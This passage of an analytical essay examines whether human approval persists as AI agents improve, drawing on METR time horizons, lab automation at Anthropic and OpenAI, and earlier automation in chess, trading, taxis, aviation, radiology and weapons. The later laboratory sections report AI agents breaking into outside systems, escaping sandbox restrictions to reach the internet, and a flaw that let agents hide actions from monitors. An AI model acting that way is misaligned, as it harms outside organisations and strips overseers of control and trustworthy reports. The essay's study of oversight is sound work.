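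Since a 2015 ruling, English courts have enforced agreed sums greater than the actual loss, provided that the sum is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks whether keeping human experts in practice could be such an interest, and he knows of no court that has accepted it. He also points out that courts will recognise the interest only if clients pay for human competence, which clients will do only if courts enforce the promise to maintain it. His model is calibrated and uses no data on actual contracts, so it shows how this market could fail to develop but not how likely that is.

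Insurers can look more closely than clients. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, points out that they could audit a firm's training logs, emergency drills and staffing. In his model, one promise can distinguish competent providers from incompetent ones only over a certain range of job sizes. At best, the width of that range is proportional to

*W* + (1 + *λ*) × *q* × *K*,

where *W* is the provider's own capital, *K* the insurer's, *λ* the insurer's mark-up and *q* the precision of its audit, from 0 to 1. Take a provider with 1 million euros, an insurer with 5 million and a mark-up of 20%. The total is 7 million with a perfect audit and 4 million with a precision of one half. With no audit it is 1 million, exactly what the provider's own money would achieve. Insurance without an audit can even discourage competence. If a whole profession pays the same rate, firms that keep their experts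 in practice subsidise those that don't.

Some insurers are offering cover for AI while others are withdrawing it. Bauer reports that dedicated AI policies with eight-figure limits per organisation appeared in 2025 and 2026, while general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the firm to bear the loss, up to the value of its assets, and so makes a human check more valuable to it, while a generous policy with no audit makes the check less valuable. Insurers who do audit will learn whether human reviewers reduce claims. If they find no difference, they will stop giving discounts for human review, and firms will lose one reason to pay for it.

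### Presence and competence

Law can keep a human present fairly reliably. A legislature can list the decisions that need a person, require directors to be people, and fine an employer who can't produce a reviewer. These rules don't lapse when AI improves, although legislators can postpone, narrow or repeal them. Neither the AI Act nor California's law requires the finance manager's approval, so whether that step remains depends on what the company itself stands to lose and on its contracts with the bank and the agent's supplier.

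Articles 14 and 26 also require competence, which is harder to secure because appointments and training records are poor evidence that a reviewer would catch an error. A regulator could instead measure results by requiring firms to use the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Suppose a reviewer had to catch at least ten of twelve planted errors a year. Someone who catches 90% of errors would pass about 89% of the time, and someone who catches half would pass about 2% of the time. Firms would have an incentive to plant easy errors, so an auditor or insurer would have to choose the errors.

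A test like this would also reveal jobs in which no reviewer can pass. The regulator would then have to forbid that use of AI, accept a machine check, or keep the person for a purpose other than catching errors and state that purpose openly.

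## Whether unreliable AI keeps humans in place

Many companies have people check AI output although no law requires it, because the AI makes mistakes. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (March 2025) gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which uses human "checkers", especially in sensitive work. George Lee, who co-heads the bank's Global Institute, attributed this to "the probabilistic nature of the technology". People who expect hybrids to last can argue that human approval will remain wherever mistakes are expensive, even if the law doesn't require it.

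Unlike a bank's demand for a signature, unreliability becomes a weaker reason to keep humans involved as AI improves. The Axios article itself ends with the warning that the human in the loop "could end up as just a placeholder".

### How small errors add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long jobs. Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *r* independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job. The job then succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ.

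| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A person who checks the work partway through can prevent much of this loss. Suppose she checks after every 25 steps, notices any mistake and sends the agent back to the last point she approved. If each step is 99% reliable, the agent takes about 129 steps on average to finish a 100-step job, compared with 273 if mistakes are found only at the end. Her checks therefore save about 145 steps, but they would save only about eight if each step were 99.9% reliable.

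The formula *r*ⁿ underestimates how often agents that fix their own mistakes will succeed, because it assumes that any error ruins the task. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten does as well as one with 99.9% reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, attributes the growing length of tasks that AI can handle mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

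How reliable each step must be also depends on the job. Bosch and colleagues interviewed a consultant on underwater robots whose customer wanted to launch autonomous operations by pressing one button. The consultant would have to break that project into 250 parts and test them. If every part has to work, each must be about 99.996% reliable for the whole operation to succeed 99% of the time.

### What time horizons measure

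METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models appear, METR gives agents over a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

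The difference matters because hardly anyone would let an agent pay suppliers if half the payments went wrong. If, for example, the odds of success halved whenever a task doubled in length, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, while OpenAI's o3 had managed around 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has also revised its estimates for other reasons. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. In March, it corrected a mistake that had affected its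 figures.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. If so, high reliability would still arrive, but later than the headline figures suggest. The 99% horizon in the illustration would reach 16 hours after between six and seven doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the average since 2019 reported in the 2025 paper, this would take just under four years, or less if the trend has sped up since.

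Another reason to expect a delay is that METR's tasks come with full instructions and a result that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and aims that nobody has written down. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. At a business conference described in Oreskovic's *How to run a company* (2026), Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero said she would let an agent "go pretty far" where the outcome is easy to test, but thought it hard to remove the person from decisions that need judgement. Errors therefore give companies reason to keep people longest in work where nobody can quickly tell whether the agent was right, although human reviewers will also find errors hardest to spot there.

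### How much the laboratories leave to their agents

AI laboratories compete intensely, and their staff know well what the agents can do. If the agents' errors were the only reason to keep people involved, we would expect these laboratories to be among the first to remove people from the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 for work without AI to AL5 for work without a human in the loop. Claude "leads" work rated AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5. Its own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records, so the figure could rise because staff write about Claude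 differently, even if the division of work stays the same.

People can supervise a task without approving each action. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before it ran. The monitor made more than a billion decisions that month, and about one in 47,000 was to block the action. Another automated system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person.

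Anthropic would have needed about 8,700 full-time reviewers to spend five seconds on each of a billion decisions. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, told the conference that Oreskovic covered, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." So errors have not kept people reviewing individual actions. At Anthropic, an automated monitor does this, and it still rejects thousands of the agents' attempted actions each month.

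People remain more involved in whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents contributed 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. METR had measured time horizons longer than eight hours by then, so these interventions fit its warning about clean tasks.

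The intervention figure covers only successful tasks. A researcher may step in either because the agent has made a mistake or because she has changed her mind, so the figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without her. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and by its judgments success rates generally rose between January and July.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, an outside organisation, which estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control and mainly used AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

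Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, a far bigger gain than 1.9. They may be overestimating the gain, or the work that AI can't speed up may be holding back the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't easily decide between these explanations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the evidence would have shown other developers how to go faster.

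### Guiding research from outside

Drexler argued that laboratories could take people out of the fast research cycle and still have them set objectives and monitor the work. The figures support his expectation that people would keep setting objectives. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. By METR's account, Anthropic has also kept humans in control while its progress nearly doubled in speed, so human direction evidently doesn't prevent a large acceleration.

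But people are still part of the cycle. They intervene in more than half of the longer successful tasks at OpenAI, and they review code at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work by June. Under Drexler's arrangement, people would stop intervening and reviewing in this way and would only provide guidance. No laboratory has tried to work that way across its research, so nobody has yet shown that guidance alone is enough.

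OpenAI also reports that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for one experiment can take thousands of lines.

One of three futures that Anthropic described in June resembles Drexler's. As The Decoder summarises it, humans keep control of the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic considers itself on this path. Each person would then direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now, and would have to rely on AI to summarise nearly all of it. They could still choose between research programmes, but would know them mainly through the summaries.

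OpenAI next aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which it says will work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Setting the questions is one of the tasks Drexler wanted people to keep. If Fortune's description is right, people would have to control the research by choosing among questions the AI proposed or by stopping work they disliked.

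### Agents that crossed their limits

Unreliable AI can do more serious harm than wasting time and computing on a failed experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

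Such failures differ from the mistakes in the table of steps because a less capable agent would have failed to break in. Better models make fewer ordinary mistakes, but they can also do more when they go beyond their instructions, so the case for controlling them doesn't necessarily weaken as they improve. It would weaken if developers also got much better at keeping agents within their instructions.

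OpenAI reacted by adding controls. On 20 July it shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In August it moved Astra, a model it had not yet released, into more secure research environments because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

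Despite those measures, another incident followed on 20 September, when an internal model used a gap in the restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after that. The automatic stop that staff expected had not happened, which caused confusion.

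This case helps in judging Drexler's idea of monitoring from outside. The people watching learned of the problem quickly but took much longer to end it, and the agent could keep working meanwhile. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so two and a half hours is a long time for an agent. The damage here seems to have been small, since the model did not find the answer it was looking for.

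OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a model release planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### What stayed after the pauses

The September pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI kept the ban on internet access during frontier training and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the September incident. It considers these protections sufficient for now but admits that future models may find other gaps.

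On one reading, failures like these lead companies to restore controls permanently. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's systems knows the risk is real. It must answer to customers, courts and insurers, and engineers have built the new restrictions into the infrastructure. The internet ban also hinders OpenAI less than one might expect, because training uses stored copies of web pages.

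Restricting a single model can also cause little disruption. In the week after OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, the computing it assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models used about 85% of the computing this freed. That gave OpenAI less reason to bring Astra back quickly, and it probably means the restriction slowed OpenAI's research as a whole less than the fall in Astra's share suggests.

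On the other reading, the controls last only until the next competitive push. Outside evaluation gives this some support. In September, after Anthropic promised independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged the same. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Among them, Apollo Research will test whether models might covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

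In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but agrees that they lack the access Altman had pledged. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, without mentioning the stronger pledge. It is too early to call this a retreat, since a first phase may lead to more, but the weaker programme came only two months after the pledge.

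Competition gives laboratories a reason to keep pauses short. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown, but President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Anthropic's models kept improving at about twice the old rate.

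The two readings fit different controls. OpenAI ended the pauses within weeks because they stopped valuable work, but it kept the network restrictions, which let the work continue. None of the measures reported so far restores human approval of individual actions. They add service boundaries, machine checks and outside scrutiny, while humans still make the higher-level decision of whether to train or release a model.

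That decision mattered in 2026, since OpenAI twice paused training and then shelved a release. If a gate survives as long as the people at it sometimes refuse, this one has survived. However, the company that gains from going ahead also makes the decision, while the assessors' job is to investigate and report. Two months of evidence is too little to show whether OpenAI would keep its internet ban if a rival gained an advantage by training on the live web.

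Anthropic may provide an earlier test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish has promised new safety measures and a report on where Anthropic stands against that policy. If the threshold has little effect on what Anthropic does next, the case for lasting controls will look weaker.

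### Rare failures that happen together

High average reliability can hide failures that affect many tasks at once. There is a sign of this in METR's results, which usually come from running an agent six times on each task. If every task near the 50% horizon were an independent coin toss, the agent would fail all six runs on about 1.6% of them. GPT-5 failed every time on around a third of tasks near its horizon, succeeded every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent again, or asking a second copy to check the first, won't help with the tasks it always fails.

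Thousands of copies of one model can share the same fault. Suppose an agent performs a million actions between updates, one update in 1,000 is faulty, and a faulty update makes 1% of the actions harmful, each causing a $10,000 loss. On average, one action in 100,000 is harmful. If a reviewer at a human gate would catch half of the harmful actions, checking a single action prevents an average of $0.05 of loss and costs $0.83, so it fails the break-even rule.

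Checking the update, by contrast, saves far more than it costs. A faulty update causes 10,000 harmful actions, or $100 million of damage. A reviewer who spends 20 hours on each update at $100 an hour costs $2,000. If she would catch half of the faulty updates, she prevents an average of $50,000 of loss per update. The agent is equally reliable in both calculations, but the results differ because one human decision here covers a million actions that can fail together.

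This argument only works if a reviewer can catch faults that automated tests miss. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people caught very few of those the machine check missed, so we can't take that ability for granted. But a reviewer of updates has days instead of seconds, and can release an update to a few customers first and look at the results. Machine checks can also fail together. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though neither organisation has verified this.

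When failures are rare, it is also hard to show that a gate has become unnecessary. A company would need about 300 million hours without a failure to establish from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that driver-assistance software meets its architect's target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A thousand cars would have to drive continuously for 34 years to accumulate that many hours.

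## What became of the human operator in earlier automation

Long before engineers could build AI agents, they automated many jobs, including some in which a person had approved or controlled what the machine now did. What happened to that person varied widely across chess, share trading, taxis, airliners, radiology and weapons.

### Chess

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, with a computer for each player to consult. Ozymandias (2019), a player who posted a history of human-computer team chess on a web forum, traces such contests to this match. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments with $132,000 in prizes set programs playing alone against teams of humans and programs, known as centaurs.

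According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used a chess program to catch blunders. Later, players let programs propose the moves and picked among them. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

The results support the sequence but suggest a later date. Nickel (2014) reports in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs did better than unassisted programs from 2005 to 2008, although the programs had some spectacular successes. After an unassisted program came third in the second tournament, Nickel wrote that the next one would probably allow more time per game, so that humans could play "a more constructive role".

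In the 2014 tournament, which Nickel directed, centaurs led unassisted programs by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 of 29 rounds. They had won 24 games, drawn 59 and lost 13, for 55.7% of the points. They had also played White, which moves first, more often than their opponents, and correcting for this reduces their share to about 54.4%. Even the uncorrected lead is weak evidence that centaurs were stronger, because two equally strong sides would be at least that far apart about 7% of the time.

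The centaurs' lead also depended on the opponent. Against a privately developed program running on very powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22. In 2014 a person could still add something to a program's play, but a good program with enough computing power could do as well without one.

The human player helped partly by knowing when to doubt a program. Nickel describes a game in which a player passed up a winning attack because several programs rated it as a draw. His opponent could see that another program had found the attack. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) found that combining two players in simulated chess teams could in principle bring large gains, but that an expert could identify only a small part of them.

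By the 2017 tournament, humans had little left to add. Ozymandias reported in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that 89% of games were drawn and that most blunders were mouse slips.

Humans lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a 2017 game that Edwards won with an opening move that people and programs had overlooked. He then won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. He says the new neural-network programs made it this hard to win. The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them drawn (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

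Gwern's date looks several years too early. Coey (2026) puts the end of the centaurs' advantage at around 2014, and in correspondence chess it probably ended a few years later. Nobody can date the end exactly, because when nearly every game is a draw, the results can't show what the human and the engine each contributed.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) describe a person who can overrule a much stronger machine as an "asymmetric error channel", because she has few chances to improve its choices and many to spoil them. If the machine is wrong on one move in ten, she helps only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong move as to spoil a right one. If it is wrong on one move in a hundred, she must be more than 99 times as likely. They add that people who select and configure the programs can still be useful. Gwern likewise says that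 human work has shifted largely to preparing openings.

People still play correspondence chess, though. Entries for the first stage of the world championship rose by 23% in 2026. Players enter because they want to play, whether or not they improve the moves.

### Electronic trading

Until the 2000s, specialists on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange matched many orders by hand. Electronic markets were faster, which mattered because a trader who reacts first gets the better price. In 2005, American regulators also adopted a rule that protected a quoted price from being bypassed only if traders could get it immediately and automatically, which put exchanges that relied on people at a disadvantage. Software now places and matches most orders, too fast for anyone to approve them individually.

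On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its order router. An engineer had installed new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody had checked the installation. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new system triggered by accident. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

The faulty trading lasted 45 minutes, so the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and Knight did not act on them that day. Once trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed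 the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Knight needed a rescue by outside investors and merged with a competitor the following year.

Regulators responded to failures like this with automatic limits. The 2010 rule that Knight broke requires firms to block orders that are erroneous or exceed preset limits. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, mentions controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Since 2013, American exchanges have also paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays outside a set band.

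Machine checks have replaced human approval of trading orders, while people set the limits and use trading pauses to work out what has gone wrong. The Knight Capital case also supports checking software updates instead of individual actions, because a colleague who spent an hour comparing the eight servers could have prevented the whole loss.

### Driverless taxis

Companies testing self-driving cars began with a safety driver at the wheel, who watched the road and took over when necessary. This driver was on the loop, and the job was dull. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes her position well.

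Cost, more than speed, pushes companies to remove safety drivers, because a self-driving taxi with a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By 1 September 2026 it operated in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

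Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger. Those miles would cost far more if Waymo had to pay a driver.

Waymo still employs people to help its cars remotely. When a car encounters something confusing, such as a blocked road, it can send a request for help to a member of staff, but its software still does the driving and can reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Tesla started later and has kept people in the car for longer. Its service in Austin opened in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one.

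Regulators allowed all this but can withdraw permission. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The suspension drove Cruise out of the business but did not bring safety drivers back to the industry.

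### Airliners

Autopilots date from the 1910s, and passenger jets have been able to land automatically since the 1960s. Airliners once carried as many as five people on the flight deck, including a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Automation eliminated those three jobs. The flight engineer's job was the last to go, after an American presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new jets safely.

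Manufacturers now want to remove one of the two pilots for part of the flight. In 2021 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, began studying an arrangement in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept. This might eventually lead to flights with a single pilot. EASA requires the arrangement to be at least as safe as flying with today's crews, and concluded that, with current cockpits, this "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the regulator wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead.

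EASA's concerns are mostly about the pilot who stays awake. He might fall ill or doze off without anyone noticing, and he would need to leave his seat for the toilet. The sleeping colleague would be groggy for some time after waking. Neither pilot would have anyone to cross-check his actions. Better autopilots won't remove these problems unless they can fly safely without a fit pilot, in which case the remaining pilot would be hard to justify too.

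Gwern says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents and doubts whether pilots make flying safer. The statistic isn't enough to settle this, because it leaves out the accidents pilots prevent. If pilots caused eight of an airline's ten accidents but prevented fifty others, removing them would make flying much more dangerous, even though "human error" would almost vanish from the records.

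Keeping the second pilot is also cheap per passenger. If she costs an airline 200 euros an hour and the aircraft carries 160 people, each of them pays 1.25 euros an hour for her. Only one or two passengers share the cost of a taxi driver's wages.

### Radiology

A radiologist interprets a scan and signs the report before other doctors act on it, so the signature is a human approval step. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. That year, Hinton said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing.

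Image analysis turned out to be only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes deciding which scan a patient needs, comparing it with earlier ones, performing procedures and talking to other doctors. Most AI products look for one or a few conditions, whereas a radiologist is expected to notice anything important on the image. Some products also did worse in hospitals whose patients or scanners differed from those in their training data. Demand for scans also grew, so radiologists usually used the time saved on one scan to read another.

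AI has gone furthest in identifying the easy cases. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI scored each mammogram, and those with low scores went to one radiologist instead of the usual two, though at least one human still looked at every mammogram. Compared with standard double reading, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, goes further by reporting some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It has had European approval since 2022 to do this when it is highly confident that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal, and it passes the rest to a person. Since it does not report any disease by itself, its worst error is to miss one, and a missed tumour may go undiscovered for months or years.

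### Weapons

Military officials have long promised to keep people in control of weapons. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) notes that Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, advocated "centaur" weapons, which would require human control. Gwern expected such promises not to last. In Gwern's account, the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, operational pressure was leading some of those people to rubber-stamp decisions, and by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

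In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that needs approval at the last moment is useless if the request can't get through. Some drones can therefore follow a target by themselves once the pilot has selected it. The pilot still makes the decision, but earlier, when they can't know whether a civilian is about to walk into view. Other weapons don't need a person to select the target. Israel's Harpy, developed decades ago, can search an area for enemy radars and attack them without further approval.

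By contrast, humans still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Their statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. But they gave up little by making it, because a country whose submarines would survive a first strike doesn't need to launch within seconds. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of five incoming American missiles was false. He was right, and no one could have made that judgment in a system that passed warnings straight to the launchers.

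### The cases side by side

Drones and nuclear weapons have separate rows because their human gates have fared so differently.

| Field | Need for speed | Who bears the loss | How easily errors are seen | Legal barrier to removal | Fate of the human gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur chess | Minutes or days per move | The player | By the end of a game, until draws hid them | None | Nominal for most moves; moved upwards to preparation |
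| Share trading | Fractions of a second | The firm, sometimes other investors | Within minutes | None for single orders | Replaced by machine checks; people set limits |
| Driverless taxis | Seconds, which a driver can manage | The company and road users | Mostly at once | Permits, which regulators have granted | Removed, with remote advice for odd cases |
| Airliners | Seconds in an emergency | Passengers, crew and airline | Obvious but very rare | Two pilots required | Moved upwards to managing the automation |
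| Radiology | Minutes to days | The patient, and the hospital if sued | Often after months or years | Product approval, medical licensing | Mostly kept; removed for some normal X-rays |
| Drones | Seconds, sometimes with no radio link | The people attacked | Often never | Weak | Moved upwards to choosing a target or area; removed in some weapons |
| Nuclear weapons | Minutes | Everyone, including the attacker | At once, but too late | Policy and a non-binding statement | Kept |

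### Conditions that go with survival

The column on errors is the most useful. In trading and taxis, mistakes show up quickly, and the machine acts so often that a record builds up. If one Waymo ride in 100,000 went seriously wrong, California would see such a case about every two days. Airline accidents are too rare to provide a record this quickly. If flying with one pilot doubled the accident rate from one in five million flights to one in 2.5 million, an airline with a million flights a year would go from an accident every five years to one every two and a half. It might need decades to be sure the rate had changed.

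Rare or delayed errors help keep a human check in place only if someone has to prove that removing it is safe. EASA kept the second pilot because nobody could demonstrate that flying with one was equally safe, and it did not have to show that single-pilot flight was dangerous. Errors by drones are also hard to see, but armies at war don't have to give an outside regulator comparable proof, so the same uncertainty makes it easier to remove the human check.

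Human approval disappears when a person can't answer in time, as in trading, or can't be reached, as on a battlefield where communications are jammed. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. A warning leaves only minutes to decide, but a country that can retaliate later has less to gain from deciding faster, and acting on a false alarm could destroy it. The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to keep human approval in laboratories. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that AI could choose routine experiments by itself while people approve the hazardous or irreversible ones.

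The human's share of the cost also matters. A driverless taxi would lose most of its purpose if the company still had to pay a driver, while a second pilot adds little to the price of a ticket. This fits the break-even rule and explains why taxi companies and airlines made different choices, even though lives are at stake in both.

Who bears the loss from an error has less effect than one might expect on whether human operators are kept. Knight Capital risked its own money without having anyone approve its orders, and Waymo removed its drivers even though it is responsible for its crashes. Bearing the loss gave both companies a reason to prevent errors, but not a reason to use people to do it. Liability may still explain why hospitals require radiologists' signatures, though its effect is hard to separate from those of licensing and the software's limits.

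Legal barriers were strongest where gates survived in civilian life, but the law alone was not enough to keep those gates in place. California issued permits for driverless cars, and European rules let ChestLink report some X-rays. Regulators relaxed their requirements once a company could show good results on a limited task. Aviation regulators similarly stopped requiring a flight engineer.

Trading best supports Gwern's argument about speed, and taxis best support the argument about cost. In both, people were removed once the machine could do the work acceptably. Chess supports Gwern's claim that people eventually introduce more errors than they correct, but it also supports Drexler, since people remained useful longest in the slowest games. Trading also fits Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions, because people stopped placing orders but still set the limits. Airliners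 best support the view that law and the need for reliability will preserve human control. Radiology supports this view too, though ChestLink suggests that human review could be dropped for one category of scan at a time.

Drones show that human approval can move to a higher-level decision and lose much of its value, because the person decides before knowing what the weapon will find. The nuclear statement is only weak evidence that people will keep the gravest decisions, since neither country has given up anything it wanted.

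### How far the comparison reaches

These six fields were not randomly sampled, and the balance between them depends on which were included. Adding lift operators and telephone switchboard operators would make removal look more common, while adding judges or surgeons would make it look less common. The conditions under which operators stayed or were removed are therefore more informative than the count, though each condition rests on only one or two cases. The outcomes may also be temporary. The flight engineer's job, for example, had survived decades of automation by 1975 but has since largely disappeared.

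The machines in all six histories were also narrow, and the people who moved up took on work that the machines couldn't do. An autopilot can hold a course but can't assess whether a one-pilot crew is safe, and Knight's router could not have reviewed its own installation. A general-purpose model can be asked to do both kinds of work. In a trading firm, it could place the orders, propose the limits, inspect the next update and write the report that the risk manager reads before approving that update.
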